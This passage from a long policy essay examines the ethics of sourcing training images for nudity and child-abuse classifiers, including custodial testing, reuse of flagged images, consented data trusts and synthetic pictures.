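Camille François, who co-wrote the favourable assessment by Rodriguez and colleagues, is from ROOST. ROOST was a launch partner for the classifier, which works with its free moderation software, Coop. This doesn't make the assessment wrong, and Rodriguez and colleagues were frank about the racial gap. But they were judging what OpenAI had published, and some of them had campaigned for such publication. François and colleagues had argued that the lack of performance data was an obstacle to good policy.

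NCMEC isn't a neutral evaluator either, because it supplied case data, helped to design the classifier and receives reports from the organisations that use it. It does have good reason to want an accurate tool, since false reports waste its staff's time.

A separate custodian could run the test instead. Suppose the Internet Watch Foundation kept a secret set of confirmed abuse images and ordinary ones. Developers would submit their classifiers, and the foundation would run them all on the same images and publish the scores. Developers could then share a benchmark without anyone getting new copies of the images. In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent testing, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

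Developers may be reluctant to take part. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which legal limits and the difficulty of testing discourage every company from publishing before its rivals do. Rodriguez and colleagues also cite fear of criticism or legal liability. OpenAI has now published first, and its most prominent figure is embarrassing. Whether other companies follow may depend on whether customers start refusing classifiers without published results.

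### Thorn's classifier and Britain's police database

Customers who use Thorn's classifier get a finished program and never handle its training images. Thorn's product, Safer, covers images and videos and also checks text for signs of exploitation. This suits a platform that wants a working detector without building one.

Customers get little help judging how well a detector works. Rodriguez and colleagues say that no developer of these classifiers except OpenAI publishes a model card, so nobody outside can tell whether Thorn's program misses images of Black children more or less often than OpenAI's. It would be unfair to treat OpenAI's classifier as more biased just because OpenAI reported the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar gaps in the other classifiers, since researchers have found them for years in software that moderates text and filters images.

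Britain relies on the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), a national collection of images that police have found in their investigations. Officers grade the images by severity for use in court, and developers have also used them to train classifiers. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers built with CAID to perform quite differently from OpenAI's.

Police files come from suspects' phones and computers, while many of NCMEC's reports come from online companies, so the two collections probably contain different kinds of images. Abuse images are also probably far more common on a suspect's laptop than on a large platform, so a detector's precision in police work may be a poor guide to its precision on a social network.

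This variety could be useful because custodians could test classifiers on each other's collections without exchanging images. If a classifier trained on American case files also did well on CAID, that would be much stronger evidence that it works than a good score on more images from the same source. If it did badly, the custodians would learn where their collections are weak.

### Who gets in, and who depends on whom

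Few organisations can train on these images, and the custodian largely decides which ones. A large company with lawyers, security staff and something to offer in return is better placed to get access than a doctoral student. This may protect the pictures better, but it may also narrow the range of people who study them. Rodriguez and colleagues say that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful" of classifiers to find new CSAM, so a flaw in one of them can affect children on many services.

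Using a finished classifier is easier, though not everyone can get access. OpenAI charges nothing for its classifier, and ROOST's Coop provides free tools for the reviewing and reporting that OpenAI requires. This should help small platforms without a safety team. In its moderation guide, OpenAI tells developers never to submit known CSAM and not to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model. Approved organisations may use the special classifier to check images.

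These rules seem sensible for such a dangerous subject, but they leave small platforms dependent on a few institutions. OpenAI could change the classifier, start charging for it or withdraw it, and a platform without its own training data could not build a replacement. The company is also offering new investigative tools to police child-safety units, subject to authorisation. So one company may supply software both to the platforms that report suspects and to the officers who investigate them, which is another reason for someone else to measure the software's errors.

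ROOST argues that small platforms are better off with a free tool that somebody else controls than with none. A small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Classifiers for new CSAM have often been too expensive for small platforms. A free one is the better option for them, provided they keep their hash matching and human reviewers in case it fails or disappears.

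### The children were still not asked

Controlled access does a lot to prevent leaks but very little to address consent. The children in NCMEC's case files never agreed to be abused, to be pictured or to have the images used to train a commercial company's classifier. A defender can say that the images were already in the files and that training created no public copy. That reduces the risk to the people shown, but it doesn't give them any say in how the images are used.

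Almost all the survivors in the Australian survey wanted one. Most of them may find controlled access acceptable, but it could still take place without their knowledge.

Unlike a scraper, a custodian sometimes knows who the person in a picture is, as C3P did with some of the children in NudeNet. It could publish which uses it permits, tell identified survivors who want to know, and leave out the pictures of anyone who objects, though it could not ask children whom nobody has identified. An objection made after training would be harder to honour, because deleting a photograph doesn't remove its influence on the finished classifier, but the custodian could exclude it from the next version.

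The other danger is that training becomes a reason to keep pictures that most of the surveyed survivors would rather have destroyed. If a custodian needs an image for a prosecution or to identify a child, training adds a new use without extending how long the image is kept. But if the custodian would otherwise have deleted the image, it still exists because of the classifier project. Custodians should therefore set deletion dates by what investigations need, and let developers use only the images still held at the time.

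### X's refusal of a data request

Platforms hold far more pictures than any charity, and they decide who may study them. In late 2025, a Dutch team asked X for data on the risks of its chatbot, Grok, but X declined. The team, which wrote *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, had applied under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request publicly available data to study systemic risks.

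The researchers collected the data anyway. They set up ten accounts and repeatedly requested the latest public conversations through the channel that X's website uses, with a limit of about 3,000 requests a day. They gathered more than two million conversations in just over five weeks. They admit that this probably broke X's rules and call it a last resort. Their ethics board approved the study. They kept the data on secure servers, ran the analysis on their own machines and shared nothing with third parties.

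Despite X's refusal, a university team obtained its own copy of intimate images of people who, in most cases, had probably not consented to them. The team might not have needed that copy if X had let it run its analysis on X's computers. The study had a strong public purpose, since in early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over the same kind of imagery. But the people in the pictures had no more say in the research than the people in a scraped nudity dataset.

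The case is one request to one company, so it can't show how platforms behave in general. It does show that X had a greater conflict of interest than NCMEC has, because X could decide whether to help the team measure harm caused by a product on its own service. A platform may turn away researchers who want to count its failures, even if it welcomes help improving its filters.

Permission under Article 40(12) wouldn't have provided moderated nudity in any case, because it covers only public data and a picture is no longer public once a platform removes it. Under another part of the act, regulators can require platforms to give vetted researchers non-public data, again for studying systemic risks. Testing a platform's classifier would seem to fit that purpose better than training a new one.

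### Would the same approach work for adult nudity?

Platforms report CSAM, police seize it, and a few authorised bodies hold it centrally, largely because the law bars everyone else from keeping it. Adult nudity is mostly lawful, so nobody has a comparable reason to gather it in one place. Researchers also have less incentive to negotiate for access to adult images, because they can often download the ones they want within hours.

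StopNCII can't supply training images, although it may look like the nearest equivalent to NCMEC. The victim's own device calculates the fingerprint, and the picture never leaves the device. This is a large part of the service's appeal to people who don't want another stranger to see the photograph. Collecting the pictures for training would give victims less reason to trust StopNCII.

Police hold some nonconsensual images of adults as evidence, but these are probably scattered among many local forces, and there is no obvious adult counterpart to CAID. A national archive could bring them together, but it would create an attractive new target for thieves and blackmailers. Victims who went to the police to have a photograph removed might also be horrified to learn that the police had added it to a database.

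Platforms are therefore the most plausible custodians. A platform that moderates nudity could keep some removed pictures on a closed system, run outside researchers' classifiers on them, and return only the scores. Whether it may put flagged images to a new use is a separate question, but the method would be technically the same as for CSAM and would let researchers test their classifiers on the kinds of picture that platforms receive.

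Platforms' labels would be much less reliable than those from a criminal case, because moderators seldom know the person's age or whether they consented. Moderators also fail to remove some pictures. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites an audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues in which all the pictures reported as nonconsensual nudity were still online three weeks later, while X quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright. A dataset of what X had removed would have left out the pictures reported through the route meant for victims.

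A research group could also put an existing scraped dataset on a closed system and let others run their programs there. This would be better than posting it online, because it would stop new copies. But the group would know no more than before about who was in the pictures, how old those people were or where the pictures came from, and it might be storing abuse material without knowing it.

The gain would also be smaller, because existing tools already find nearly all plain pornography. A new archive of ordinary adult nudes would therefore be hard to justify, even under strict control. If platforms do open their moderated images to researchers, they should offer them for testing first, since testing requires fewer images than training and would show whether more are needed.

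## Does reusing images that were already flagged avoid the problem?

Even without a custodian's help, developers can usually reuse something that already exists. Platforms hold flagged content, meaning images that users, moderators or software have marked as breaking a rule or a law. Researchers still have datasets scraped years ago, and almost anyone can run a pretrained classifier without seeing the images it was trained on. Reuse is often better than collecting more images, but how much better depends on what the developer reuses.

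| What the developer reuses | Argument for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Images a platform has removed | No new intrusion, because the platform already has the picture | The person shown may have wanted it gone |
| An existing dataset | No new search for abusive pictures | Each download creates another copy |
| A pretrained classifier | Very little added harm, because the developer receives no pictures | The original wrong made the classifier possible |

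### Facebook's training on flagged pictures

Facebook introduced a tool in 2019 to find nonconsensual intimate images before anyone reported them. *Inside Facebook's efforts to stop revenge porn before it spreads* (Solon and Ingram, 2019) reports that the company was assessing about half a million reports of such images and sextortion every month. To get enough training examples, the company used nude and near-nude pictures that its reviewers had already flagged.

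CBS News' *Facebook Is Now Using AI In Battle Against 'Revenge Porn'* describes the training set as pictures that Facebook had confirmed to be nonconsensual. If so, everyone in the set was a victim. On Solon and Ingram's description, the set could also have included many consenting adults whose pictures merely broke Facebook's rules on nudity, and their complaints would be quite different from the victims'.

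The case for reusing flagged images is fairly strong. Nobody has to search abusive forums for examples, and a reviewer has already seen each picture. Flagged posts also come with captions and comments, which a scraped folder of nudes usually lacks. Facebook trained its tool to look for a nearly nude picture together with shaming text, and it treated a laughing emoji beside a phrase like "look at this" as a clue. The text helps with a problem that more photographs can't solve, because a picture alone doesn't show whether anyone consented.

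Reusing flagged images only partly avoids the problem. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies content moderation at UCLA, told Solon and Ingram that people already struggle to judge intent, and she doubted that software would do better. Facebook sent what the tool flagged to human reviewers and did not expect it to catch every case.

### What a victim asks for when she reports a picture

One woman told Solon and Ingram that she and dozens of her friends had reported naked pictures of her on Instagram, which removed them in about 20 minutes. She wanted the pictures to disappear. If a platform removes a picture from public view but keeps it to train a classifier, the picture still exists on the company's servers, for a purpose the person in it never agreed to.

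The platform can't rely on its terms of service here, even if they allow it to reuse uploads. The uploader accepted those terms, and in cases of abuse the uploader is often the abuser.

A defender could reply that the new purpose is close to the old one, because the victim and the developer both want to stop this kind of abuse. That is partly true. Keeping a fingerprint of her picture helps stop copies of it, which is what she asked for, but training on the picture mainly helps other people. Many victims might agree to that, but the platform would have to ask. It could ask some weeks after the removal, when she is under less pressure, and treat silence as a refusal.

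People whose lawful pictures a platform has removed may object for the opposite reason. If moderators take down a sex worker's advertisement and the platform trains a detector on it, her picture helps the detector find and remove more pictures like it. If the removal was a mistake, the detector is trained on an incorrect label.

Training also requires storing the images, which creates a risk of theft. Facebook tried to limit this risk in a different program, which began in 2017 and invited Australians to send in intimate pictures they feared someone might post. A trained moderator looked at each picture briefly, software converted it into a fingerprint, and Facebook deleted the original after seven days to avoid building up a database that hackers could steal. Many people still balked at the idea. One victim told Solon and Ingram she never used the service because she was "so afraid these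 photos would somehow be leaked again".

A training set is the kind of database that Facebook tried to avoid creating. Developers usually want to keep one for much longer than a week to retrain the classifier, compare versions and study its mistakes. Controlled-access training would limit who could reach the pictures, but somebody would still have to store them. The law may require a platform to keep some of them as evidence anyway, but a second copy for training adds another place they could be stolen from.

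### Old datasets and finished classifiers

Reusing an old dataset avoids again scraping the sites where abusive pictures turn up, so it adds no new people to the collection. This is a reasonable argument for a group that already has a lawful copy. But a group that has to download the dataset creates another copy and increases the number of people who can leak it.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection advises distributors and users of datasets to take steps to keep out abuse material, if necessary with help from organisations that can verify images. It also wants distributors to give users a way to report anything they find. Following this advice would catch many known images of children, but there is no equivalent check for adults. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, partner companies can use its fingerprints only to check uploads to their own platforms. StopNCII would have to change that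 rule before a university could check an old dataset against its list. Most people who have used the service would probably welcome the change, although it too would mean using their fingerprints for a new purpose.

Pretrained classifiers avoid most of these difficulties, because each additional user does almost no direct harm to the people in the training pictures. McDonald and colleagues advised using one, but an obvious choice was NudeNet's classifier, which more than half of the 50 projects that C3P examined relied on. A researcher could therefore have followed the most careful guidance available in 2024 and still depended on images of abused children.

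A classifier can also repeat the faults of its training data. If the labellers treated breastfeeding as pornography, for example, the classifier will tend to do the same, and a user who can't see the data will have trouble finding out why. These faults can spread when developers use one classifier to sort training images for the next, as they often do with large datasets.

Still, refusing to use a tainted classifier could make things worse. If every team rejected NudeNet's program and trained its own, each would need pictures, and many would probably scrape them. For a team with no better option, the existing program may be the least harmful choice. Some tasks have alternatives. Park (2024), a policy executive at OpenAI, notes in a letter to two US senators that anyone can use the company's moderation tool for free. But a different classifier avoids the ethical problem only if its training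 pictures came from a better source, so developers who offer one should say where they got the pictures.

### The debate over findings from Nazi experiments

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about whether doctors may use the results of experiments that should never have taken place, such as those the Nazis conducted. Those experiments were far worse than scraping photographs, and the comparison is useful only because people make similar arguments in both cases about using the products of a past wrong.

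Nazi scientists at the Dachau concentration camp held prisoners in freezing water or left them naked in the cold to study hypothermia. They experimented on 300 to 400 people and killed about 80. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, recalls that Robert Pozos, an expert on hypothermia, asked him in 1988 about using the results. Pozos had studied volunteers for years but had never cooled them to anywhere near a lethal temperature, which only the Nazis had done. Some scientists believed the results could save lives, while others argued that measurements from starving, sick prisoners were almost worthless.

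The complicity objection to using results from the Dachau experiments is that someone who knowingly benefits from a wrong takes some part in it, or at least treats it as acceptable. The usual reply is that a doctor today can't cause or prevent what happened there, and can use the results while condemning the people who produced them. This reply is convincing when the later use is far removed from the original act. It applies much better to a developer who runs a finished classifier than to one who downloads the dataset, because downloading makes another unauthorised copy of the images, which repeats part of the wrong.

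The incentive argument is that if people can benefit from unethical research, others may be tempted to do more of it. *When Research Serves Good Purposes* argues that an organisation creates this incentive when it apologises for wrongdoing but keeps the advantages. The argument is stronger for nudity datasets than for the Dachau results, because most of the datasets' makers are alive and gain citations and reputation when others use their work, while few, if any, of the Nazi doctors are alive to benefit. It hardly applies to pictures a platform has removed, since abusers don't post them to help train a detector.

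The remaining objection is about respect. The Conversation's *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?* argues that using the data would be wrong even if some good came of it, because principles matter as well as consequences. Using the results treats the victims as a resource again. Some people reply that saving lives would give the victims' suffering meaning, but this still judges the victims by their usefulness. A better reply is that refusing to save a living patient doesn't restore anyone's dignity, and that doctors can show respect by being open about where the knowledge came from.

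The article also considers using the data in secret, which would spare the victims' families distress, but rejects this because it is deceptive. Platforms that quietly train on reported pictures should face the same criticism.

The American Medical Association allows very few exceptions. Schweikart and Chaet (2021), in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics’ Opinions*, explain that under its code, using or publishing data from unethical experiments may be permissible only when three conditions hold:

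- Rigorous scientific analysis has validated the data.
- No other data of the kind exist.
- People would certainly die without the knowledge.

Doctors must then disclose where the data came from, describe what was unethical, give compelling reasons for using them and express respect for the victims.

A scraped collection of ordinary adult nudes would fail this test, because there are other ways to get such pictures and existing tools already detect most plain pornography. Child abuse images come closer to passing because there may be no adequate substitute, but a developer could rarely show that a child would certainly die without the classifier. That condition is arguably too strict here, since abuse can ruin a life without ending it. Caplan describes a broader exception he defended thirty years earlier, for information that is the only way to save lives or prevent disability or intense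 suffering. A classifier for novel CSAM might well meet it.

The duty to disclose would be easy to adopt whatever one thinks of the rest. Caplan warns that tainted information tends to disappear into the general body of knowledge, until people who use it no longer know how it was obtained. This is very likely with pretrained classifiers, because a developer can add one to a product with a few lines of code. Whoever distributes NudeNet's classifier could at least state on its download page that its training data included images of abused children.

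### Where the comparison with images breaks down

The most important difference is that people in nudity datasets are often still alive. The simple case for using the Nazi data, as The Conversation sets it out, depends on the premise that those who died cannot be harmed further. A living person whose picture is in a training set can still be blackmailed with it or lose a job because of it.

A finding is also much easier to separate from its victims than a photograph is. A table of survival times at different water temperatures identifies nobody, while an intimate picture still shows the person. If the original wrong was copying or sharing the picture without consent, copying it again continues that wrong. A finished classifier is more like the table, which is a good reason to judge pretrained classifiers less harshly than stored images, though not to ignore how developers made them.

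Living people can also speak for themselves. Camp survivors attended the conference Caplan organised on the Dachau data, and their views carried great weight. He observes that people seemed to invoke the survivors' opinions less often as the survivors died. Platforms can usually contact someone who has reported her own picture, so they don't need to guess what she wants.

Researchers can ask willing adults for photographs, so the claim that tainted material is the only source is much harder to defend for adult nudity than for the Dachau experiments, which nobody could ethically repeat.

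### What flagged collections leave out

Flagged collections also have a technical weakness because, like NCMEC's case files, they contain only what a person or an earlier tool caught. This weakness would remain even if everyone pictured agreed to the use.

Two cases at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how this can happen. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, concerned AI-generated nudes of two famous women, one American and one Indian. Meta had already added the American woman's picture to a bank of known violating images, so its software removed a new copy automatically. A user reported the Indian woman's picture, but the report closed automatically when nobody reviewed it within 48 hours. An appeal also closed automatically, and Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case.

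Meta told the Board that it had relied on media reports when it added the American woman's picture to the bank, and that there had been none about the other woman's. The Board pointed out that many victims are not in the public eye. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the bank stores fingerprints rather than pictures for training. But a training set drawn from the same decisions could also miss pictures because the media hadn't reported on them.

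The person shown may also have to report the picture herself before the platform counts it as nonconsensual. In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a later case, a user reported an Instagram video as impersonating a friend. Nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board intervened. Meta then left the video up, saying it had no indication that the woman was a real person, although it would have removed the video if she had reported it. She had already closed her account. The Board overturned Meta's decision.

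Reporting is difficult even for people who have an account. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) compared the reporting systems of seven large platforms and found most of them burdensome and opaque. Victims may also be unable to see the pictures they need to report. Two told Solon and Ingram that abusers had shared their pictures in private group chats they couldn't open. A collection of confirmed cases will therefore tend to over-represent people who discover the picture, understand the form and keep trying.

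A platform's definition of an intimate picture can leave out pictures that cause serious harm. Facebook's research found a case in India where a harasser sent a woman's family and employer a photograph of her in a swimming pool with a man. Both were fully clothed, so the photograph didn't break the rules on nudity, but it could do her serious harm in her community.

A hypothetical example shows how these gaps affect a classifier. Suppose two groups of people each appear in 1,000 abusive images on a platform, and existing tools and reports find 60% of the images of group A and 90% of those of group B. The platform trains a classifier on the images found, and it detects 95% of images like those already flagged but only 30% of the kind previously missed.

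| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Already flagged | 600 | 900 |
| Never flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Recall measured on flagged images | 95% | 95% |
| Recall on all abusive images | 69% | 88.5% |

Group A had worse protection to begin with, and now supplies only 40% of the training images, although it appears in half of the abusive images. The test results are also misleading, because recall is 95% for both groups if the platform tests the classifier on flagged images that it kept out of training. Among all the abusive images, the classifier finds 690 of group A's (570 flagged and 120 unflagged) and 885 of group B's. The platform could honestly report equal performance while missing almost three times as many images of group A as of group B.

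The developer could balance the totals by making each image of group A count one and a half times in training. But this only gives more weight to the kinds of image that the old tools could already find. To find the kinds they missed, reviewers would have to look through unflagged pictures. If one in 100,000 of those were an abusive image of group A, reviewers would have to open about 30 million pictures to find 300, and nearly all of the pictures would be innocent and many would be private. Reusing flagged images was supposed to avoid such a search. The platform could narrow the search by working with support groups for the people its tools serve badly, provided the victims agreed.

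### Fingerprints made on the victim's own device

Two reporting services let victims report a picture without sharing it. StopNCII, which Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, is for people who were over 18 in the picture. Take It Down, which NCMEC runs, is for nude or sexual pictures of people who were under 18 in the picture, even if they are adults now (NCMEC, 2026).

With both, software on the user's phone or computer calculates the picture's fingerprint, and the service passes only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can block or remove matching pictures. StopNCII doesn't require a name or an email address. It gives the user a case number and a PIN that she can use later to withdraw her fingerprints, although companies reserve the right to keep enforcing their rules once they know of them. A victim whose picture has already been used to train a classifier has no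 comparable way to withdraw it.

These services now operate on a large scale, as the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* shows. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* reports that Google will use the fingerprints too. Park says OpenAI also checks image uploads against Take It Down's list, except for some customers who meet strict requirements. This should make it harder to alter a listed picture with OpenAI's image generators.

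The services have several limits:

- The user normally needs a copy of the picture, which she won't have if someone filmed her secretly.
- Cropping a picture or adding a filter may prevent a match.
- Only participating platforms check the lists, and the method doesn't work on encrypted services.
- StopNCII doesn't accept requests on someone else's behalf.
- Take It Down is anonymous, so it can't tell users whether a platform has found their picture.

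Nobody sees the picture when the device makes the fingerprint, but a platform's reviewers may see it later if someone uploads a copy.

The fingerprints also reveal some of what a picture shows, so NCMEC is not quite right to tell users that nobody can recreate a picture from its fingerprint. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) used inexpensive hardware to recover rough likenesses from the fingerprints of ordinary celebrity photographs. The likenesses showed features such as hair colour and face shape. All four fingerprinting methods they tested were vulnerable, including the one Take It Down uses and both of those StopNCII uses for photos.

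Their experiment used faces, so it doesn't show how much of an intimate picture an attacker could recover. An attacker would also need to obtain the fingerprints. Sending a fingerprint is still much safer than sending the photograph, but NCMEC's assurance is too strong. Hawkes and colleagues recommend guarding fingerprints almost as carefully as the pictures, and using cryptographic methods that let platforms check for matches without receiving the fingerprints in readable form.

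These services show how a platform could reuse a report without keeping the picture, though they don't replace classifiers. SWGfL wants platforms to share the fingerprint of any image they have verified as nonconsensual, so that others can block it too. The victim would have to report the picture only once, and the platform could delete the original as soon as the law allowed, much as Facebook did with the pictures people sent it in advance.

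## Can consented, synthetic or non-nude images do the same job?

Developers can get images from custodians, platforms and old datasets instead of scraping them, but most of the people pictured never agreed to have their images used for training. A developer could instead ask willing adults for pictures, train on pictures in which nobody is naked, or generate pictures of people who don't exist. The developer may also be able to skip training and give written rules to a general AI model that can already interpret images. All of these approaches work to some extent, but they work better for detecting adult nudity than child abuse.

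### A data trust for intimate pictures

Cintaqia and colleagues criticized scraping and proposed a data trust, in which a steward would manage nude and sexual images on behalf of people who had agreed to contribute them for research. Contributors would give informed consent on a continuing basis and help govern the trust.

A research group would presumably apply to the trust, describe its project and accept conditions, such as publishing no examples and deleting everything by a set date. Contributors or their representatives would decide which kinds of project to allow. They might accept a filter that blurs unwanted nudes in private messages but refuse a tool that removes sex workers' advertisements. The steward could also require the group to train its model on the trust's computers, so that the pictures never leave them.

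Using consented images would meet the objection that nobody asked the people shown, provided the consent is good enough. Rolan and Lewis (2024), in *The perpetual twilight of records*, argue that people should give consent freely, before the use and for a specific purpose, with a real chance to ask questions and to change their minds later. Some datasets fall well short of this even though their makers can point to a consent form. Rolan and Lewis list one collection of faces taken from Australia's passport database, where applicants had to accept secondary use of their photographs as part of the terms, which someone who needs a passport can't easily refuse.

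The closest working precedent for the trust is a project on recordings of British choirs, connected with the Serpentine arts organisation in London. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* describes the project's legal and governance framework. The organisers hired a data steward to help people take part in decisions about how AI developers use the recordings. They report difficulties with collective decision-making and with the law.

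Collective decisions would probably be even harder for a trust that held nude photographs. A choir already meets regularly and can discuss its recordings openly, while the contributors of intimate pictures would mostly be strangers with good reasons to stay anonymous, even from one another. A leak would also harm them far more. The choir experiment shows that an institution can set up a trust, but it doesn't show whether anyone would join one for nude photographs.

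### Who would contribute, and for what pay?

Many adults have suitable pictures. *Did They Consent to That?* (Qin, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports that as many as eight in ten adults share intimate content. But sending a photograph to a partner is very different from giving it to a laboratory, so people who make such pictures for work are likelier contributors. Qin and colleagues interviewed 52 European creators of intimate content, and their team included members of the European Sex Workers Rights Alliance. A data trust would need similar partners.

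Rolan and Lewis planned a consented dataset of adult pornography at Monash University's AiLECS Lab, which works with the Australian Federal Police on detecting child abuse material. They proposed treating sex workers and others in the adult industry as stakeholders in the data instead of as research subjects. This matters because performers risk helping to build a tool that hides their own lawful work, and they would have little reason to join without real power over how the data may be used.

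They would also expect to be paid, since the trust would be asking for something they normally sell. Money could persuade someone in financial trouble to hand over pictures they would otherwise keep private. Payment doesn't make consent worthless, because we usually treat people's agreement to do unpleasant jobs for money as valid. Requiring contributors to return the money if they left would be a more serious problem. The trust could pay for people's time at ordinary modelling rates and let anyone who withdraws keep the money.

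Payment also attracts fraud. Someone could sell an ex-partner's pictures, or pictures of themselves at 17. For its collection of childhood photographs, the AiLECS Lab asks only for an email address, and it has no real way to check that contributors have permission from other people in the picture. Such light checks are a sensible compromise for ordinary childhood photographs but would be reckless for nudes. A trust would have to verify age and identity, and should have a separate organisation do so, so that names aren't stored with the nude pictures. The trust could also photograph contributors itself.

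The data company Defined.ai already sells selfies and videos to train models that detect content such as nudity. On its sales page, *Sensitive Images and Videos*, the company says it collected them with "fair compensation and full consent", but it offers no evidence for this there. Buyers receive a perpetual licence and may sell any model they build. It is hard to see how a contributor could withdraw her consent once a customer has a permanent right to use her picture.

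### Would volunteers' pictures resemble the real ones?

Volunteers will differ from the people in abusive images. A woman whose family might attack her over a nude photograph is very unlikely to contribute one, although she may need protection more than most. Rolan and Lewis expect unequal internet access to skew their own collection too. They plan to document the gaps and recruit through community groups.

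The pictures will also differ, because Defined.ai's selfies come from front-facing phone cameras, whereas a hidden camera might film from a shelf in bad light. Unlike a scraper, a data trust can commission the images it lacks. Consenting adults could re-create the camera angles, darkness and poor image quality of secret recordings for a classifier to learn from. This may be the best answer to developers who say they need examples of abuse, although they would still have to check that a classifier trained on staged pictures recognises real secret recordings.

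### Withdrawing a picture after training

Removing a picture from a well-kept collection is fairly easy. The AiLECS Lab's system records consent separately for each photograph. When one contributor realised they didn't have another person's permission for a picture, the lab deleted it and kept the rest of the submission. This is much better than the opt-out that the makers of FFHQ offer for their dataset of faces, which they collected without consent. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) calls that opt-out hollow, because people who never agreed to be in the dataset may not know they are there.

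Removing a picture's influence from a finished model is hard. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, describes retraining from scratch as the gold standard for doing this in image generators, but says it takes too much time and money. Cheaper methods, known as approximate machine unlearning, adjust the existing model but can't guarantee that the influence is gone.

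A nudity classifier is usually much smaller than an image generator, so a trust could retrain one regularly. If it retrained every three months, a withdrawn picture would influence the current version for three months at most. Customers might still have older versions, so the trust would need to run the classifier on its own servers or license each version for a limited time.

Withdrawals also make research harder to repeat, because two teams that use the collection a year apart will get different pictures. Rolan and Lewis intend to release edited versions for researchers, with assurances that nobody will keep using an old version indefinitely. That seems a reasonable compromise, but contributors should know before they sign that withdrawal may not take effect immediately.

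### Childhood photographs without nudity

In June 2022, the AiLECS Lab began asking Australian adults for ordinary photographs of themselves as children. The project, My Pictures Matter, was meant to help build a detector of child sexual abuse material without using any such material. According to Information Age, a news site of the Australian Computer Society, the working hypothesis was that a program trained on "safe" childhood pictures would detect when an abuse image departed from them. The lab accepts no nudity, even in harmless settings such as a bath.

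Asking adults for pictures of themselves as children is a clever solution to the problem of children's consent, because the person in the photograph gives permission instead of a parent. According to Monash University's *Crowdsourcing to combat child abuse*, the team also wanted contributors to be able to see how it used their data.

Recruitment fell far short of the lab's target. The lab hoped to collect at least 100,000 photographs within six months, according to iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse*. In September 2023, about 15 months after the launch, the Australian Federal Police's *AFP launches call to action to help combat child sexual abuse* reported fewer than 1,000. At that rate, collecting the 10,000 needed for the first phase alone would have taken more than 12 years, but the police still hoped to use the tool within a year. The lab does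 not appear to have announced a later total or any test results for a classifier trained on the photographs.

These numbers are discouraging for a data trust, since people are presumably more willing to donate a school portrait than a nude. But My Pictures Matter didn't pay contributors and had close ties to the police, and Rolan and Lewis acknowledge that many people are understandably suspicious about what might happen to their images. They also found that explaining consent properly made the website demanding to use, while a campaign spreads best when people pass it on without much thought. A trust that paid performers and recruited through performers' organisations might do better.

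"Different from a normal childhood photograph" is also probably a poor test for abuse. A child in a hospital bed or an elaborate costume looks unusual, and some pictures taken during abuse look ordinary. Several people who had been abused as children asked the lab whether they could contribute innocent photographs from that time. The lab welcomed them and added a note to its website that a child in a safe picture may not have had a safe childhood.

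Rolan and Lewis also describe the more conventional pairing of a program that detects children with one that detects sexual content. Both programs must flag an abuse image for the system to find it, so if each finds 90% of what it should and their errors are independent, the system will find only 81% of the abuse images. The childhood photographs would help train only the first program. Training the second requires sexual images of adults, which is why the lab also planned the consented pornography dataset. Pictures without nudity can teach a classifier what not to flag, but it has to learn what nudity looks like from another source.

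Collections of ordinary pictures also raise problems of consent and misuse. *Neglected Risks* (2025) notes that developers typically build datasets containing children's images by scraping the web without explicit consent. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports in three months about anonymous accounts that misused pictures from schools' websites and social media. Image generators can turn childhood photographs into nudes, so anyone who collects such photographs needs to guard them almost as carefully as nudes.

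### Where synthetic nudes come from

A developer can also use an image generator to produce nudes from written descriptions. Nobody poses for these pictures, so a leak shouldn't expose anyone. The developer can request thousands of combinations of posture, lighting and skin tone, and use the descriptions as rough labels.

Synthetic images still depend on a generator that had to learn what naked bodies look like. A generator that makes varied, convincing nudes has very likely learned from a great many real ones, as DeepNude's failure with men suggests. Unless its makers can show otherwise, some of those real images were probably scraped, as Stable Diffusion's training pictures were.

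Using such a generator is morally much like using a pretrained nudity classifier, but it carries two extra risks. A generator sometimes reproduces its training images, so an "invented" nude may closely resemble a real person. And researchers who come to depend on synthetic nudes have a reason to build better generators, which other people could use for abuse.

A trust could avoid tainted sources by training a generator only on its own contributors' pictures. It should ask them for separate permission for this. This approach can't be used for child abuse material because, as Kale and colleagues point out, intentionally generating such images is illegal.

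The word "synthetic" can also mislead. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a free nudity classifier from the company Freepik that was trained on 100,000 "synthetically labeled" images, meaning that software supplied the labels. Labeling by software spares human annotators from looking at the pictures, but we can't tell from the term where the pictures came from or whether the people in them agreed.

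### How much accuracy is lost with synthetic pictures?

Classifiers trained only on synthetic pictures can do very badly on real ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) showed this by comparing networks trained on real ImageNet photographs with networks trained on the output of 13 versions of image generators. The comparison used ordinary ImageNet categories, not nudes.

| Source of training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on synthetic pictures from the same source |
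|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | Not tested |
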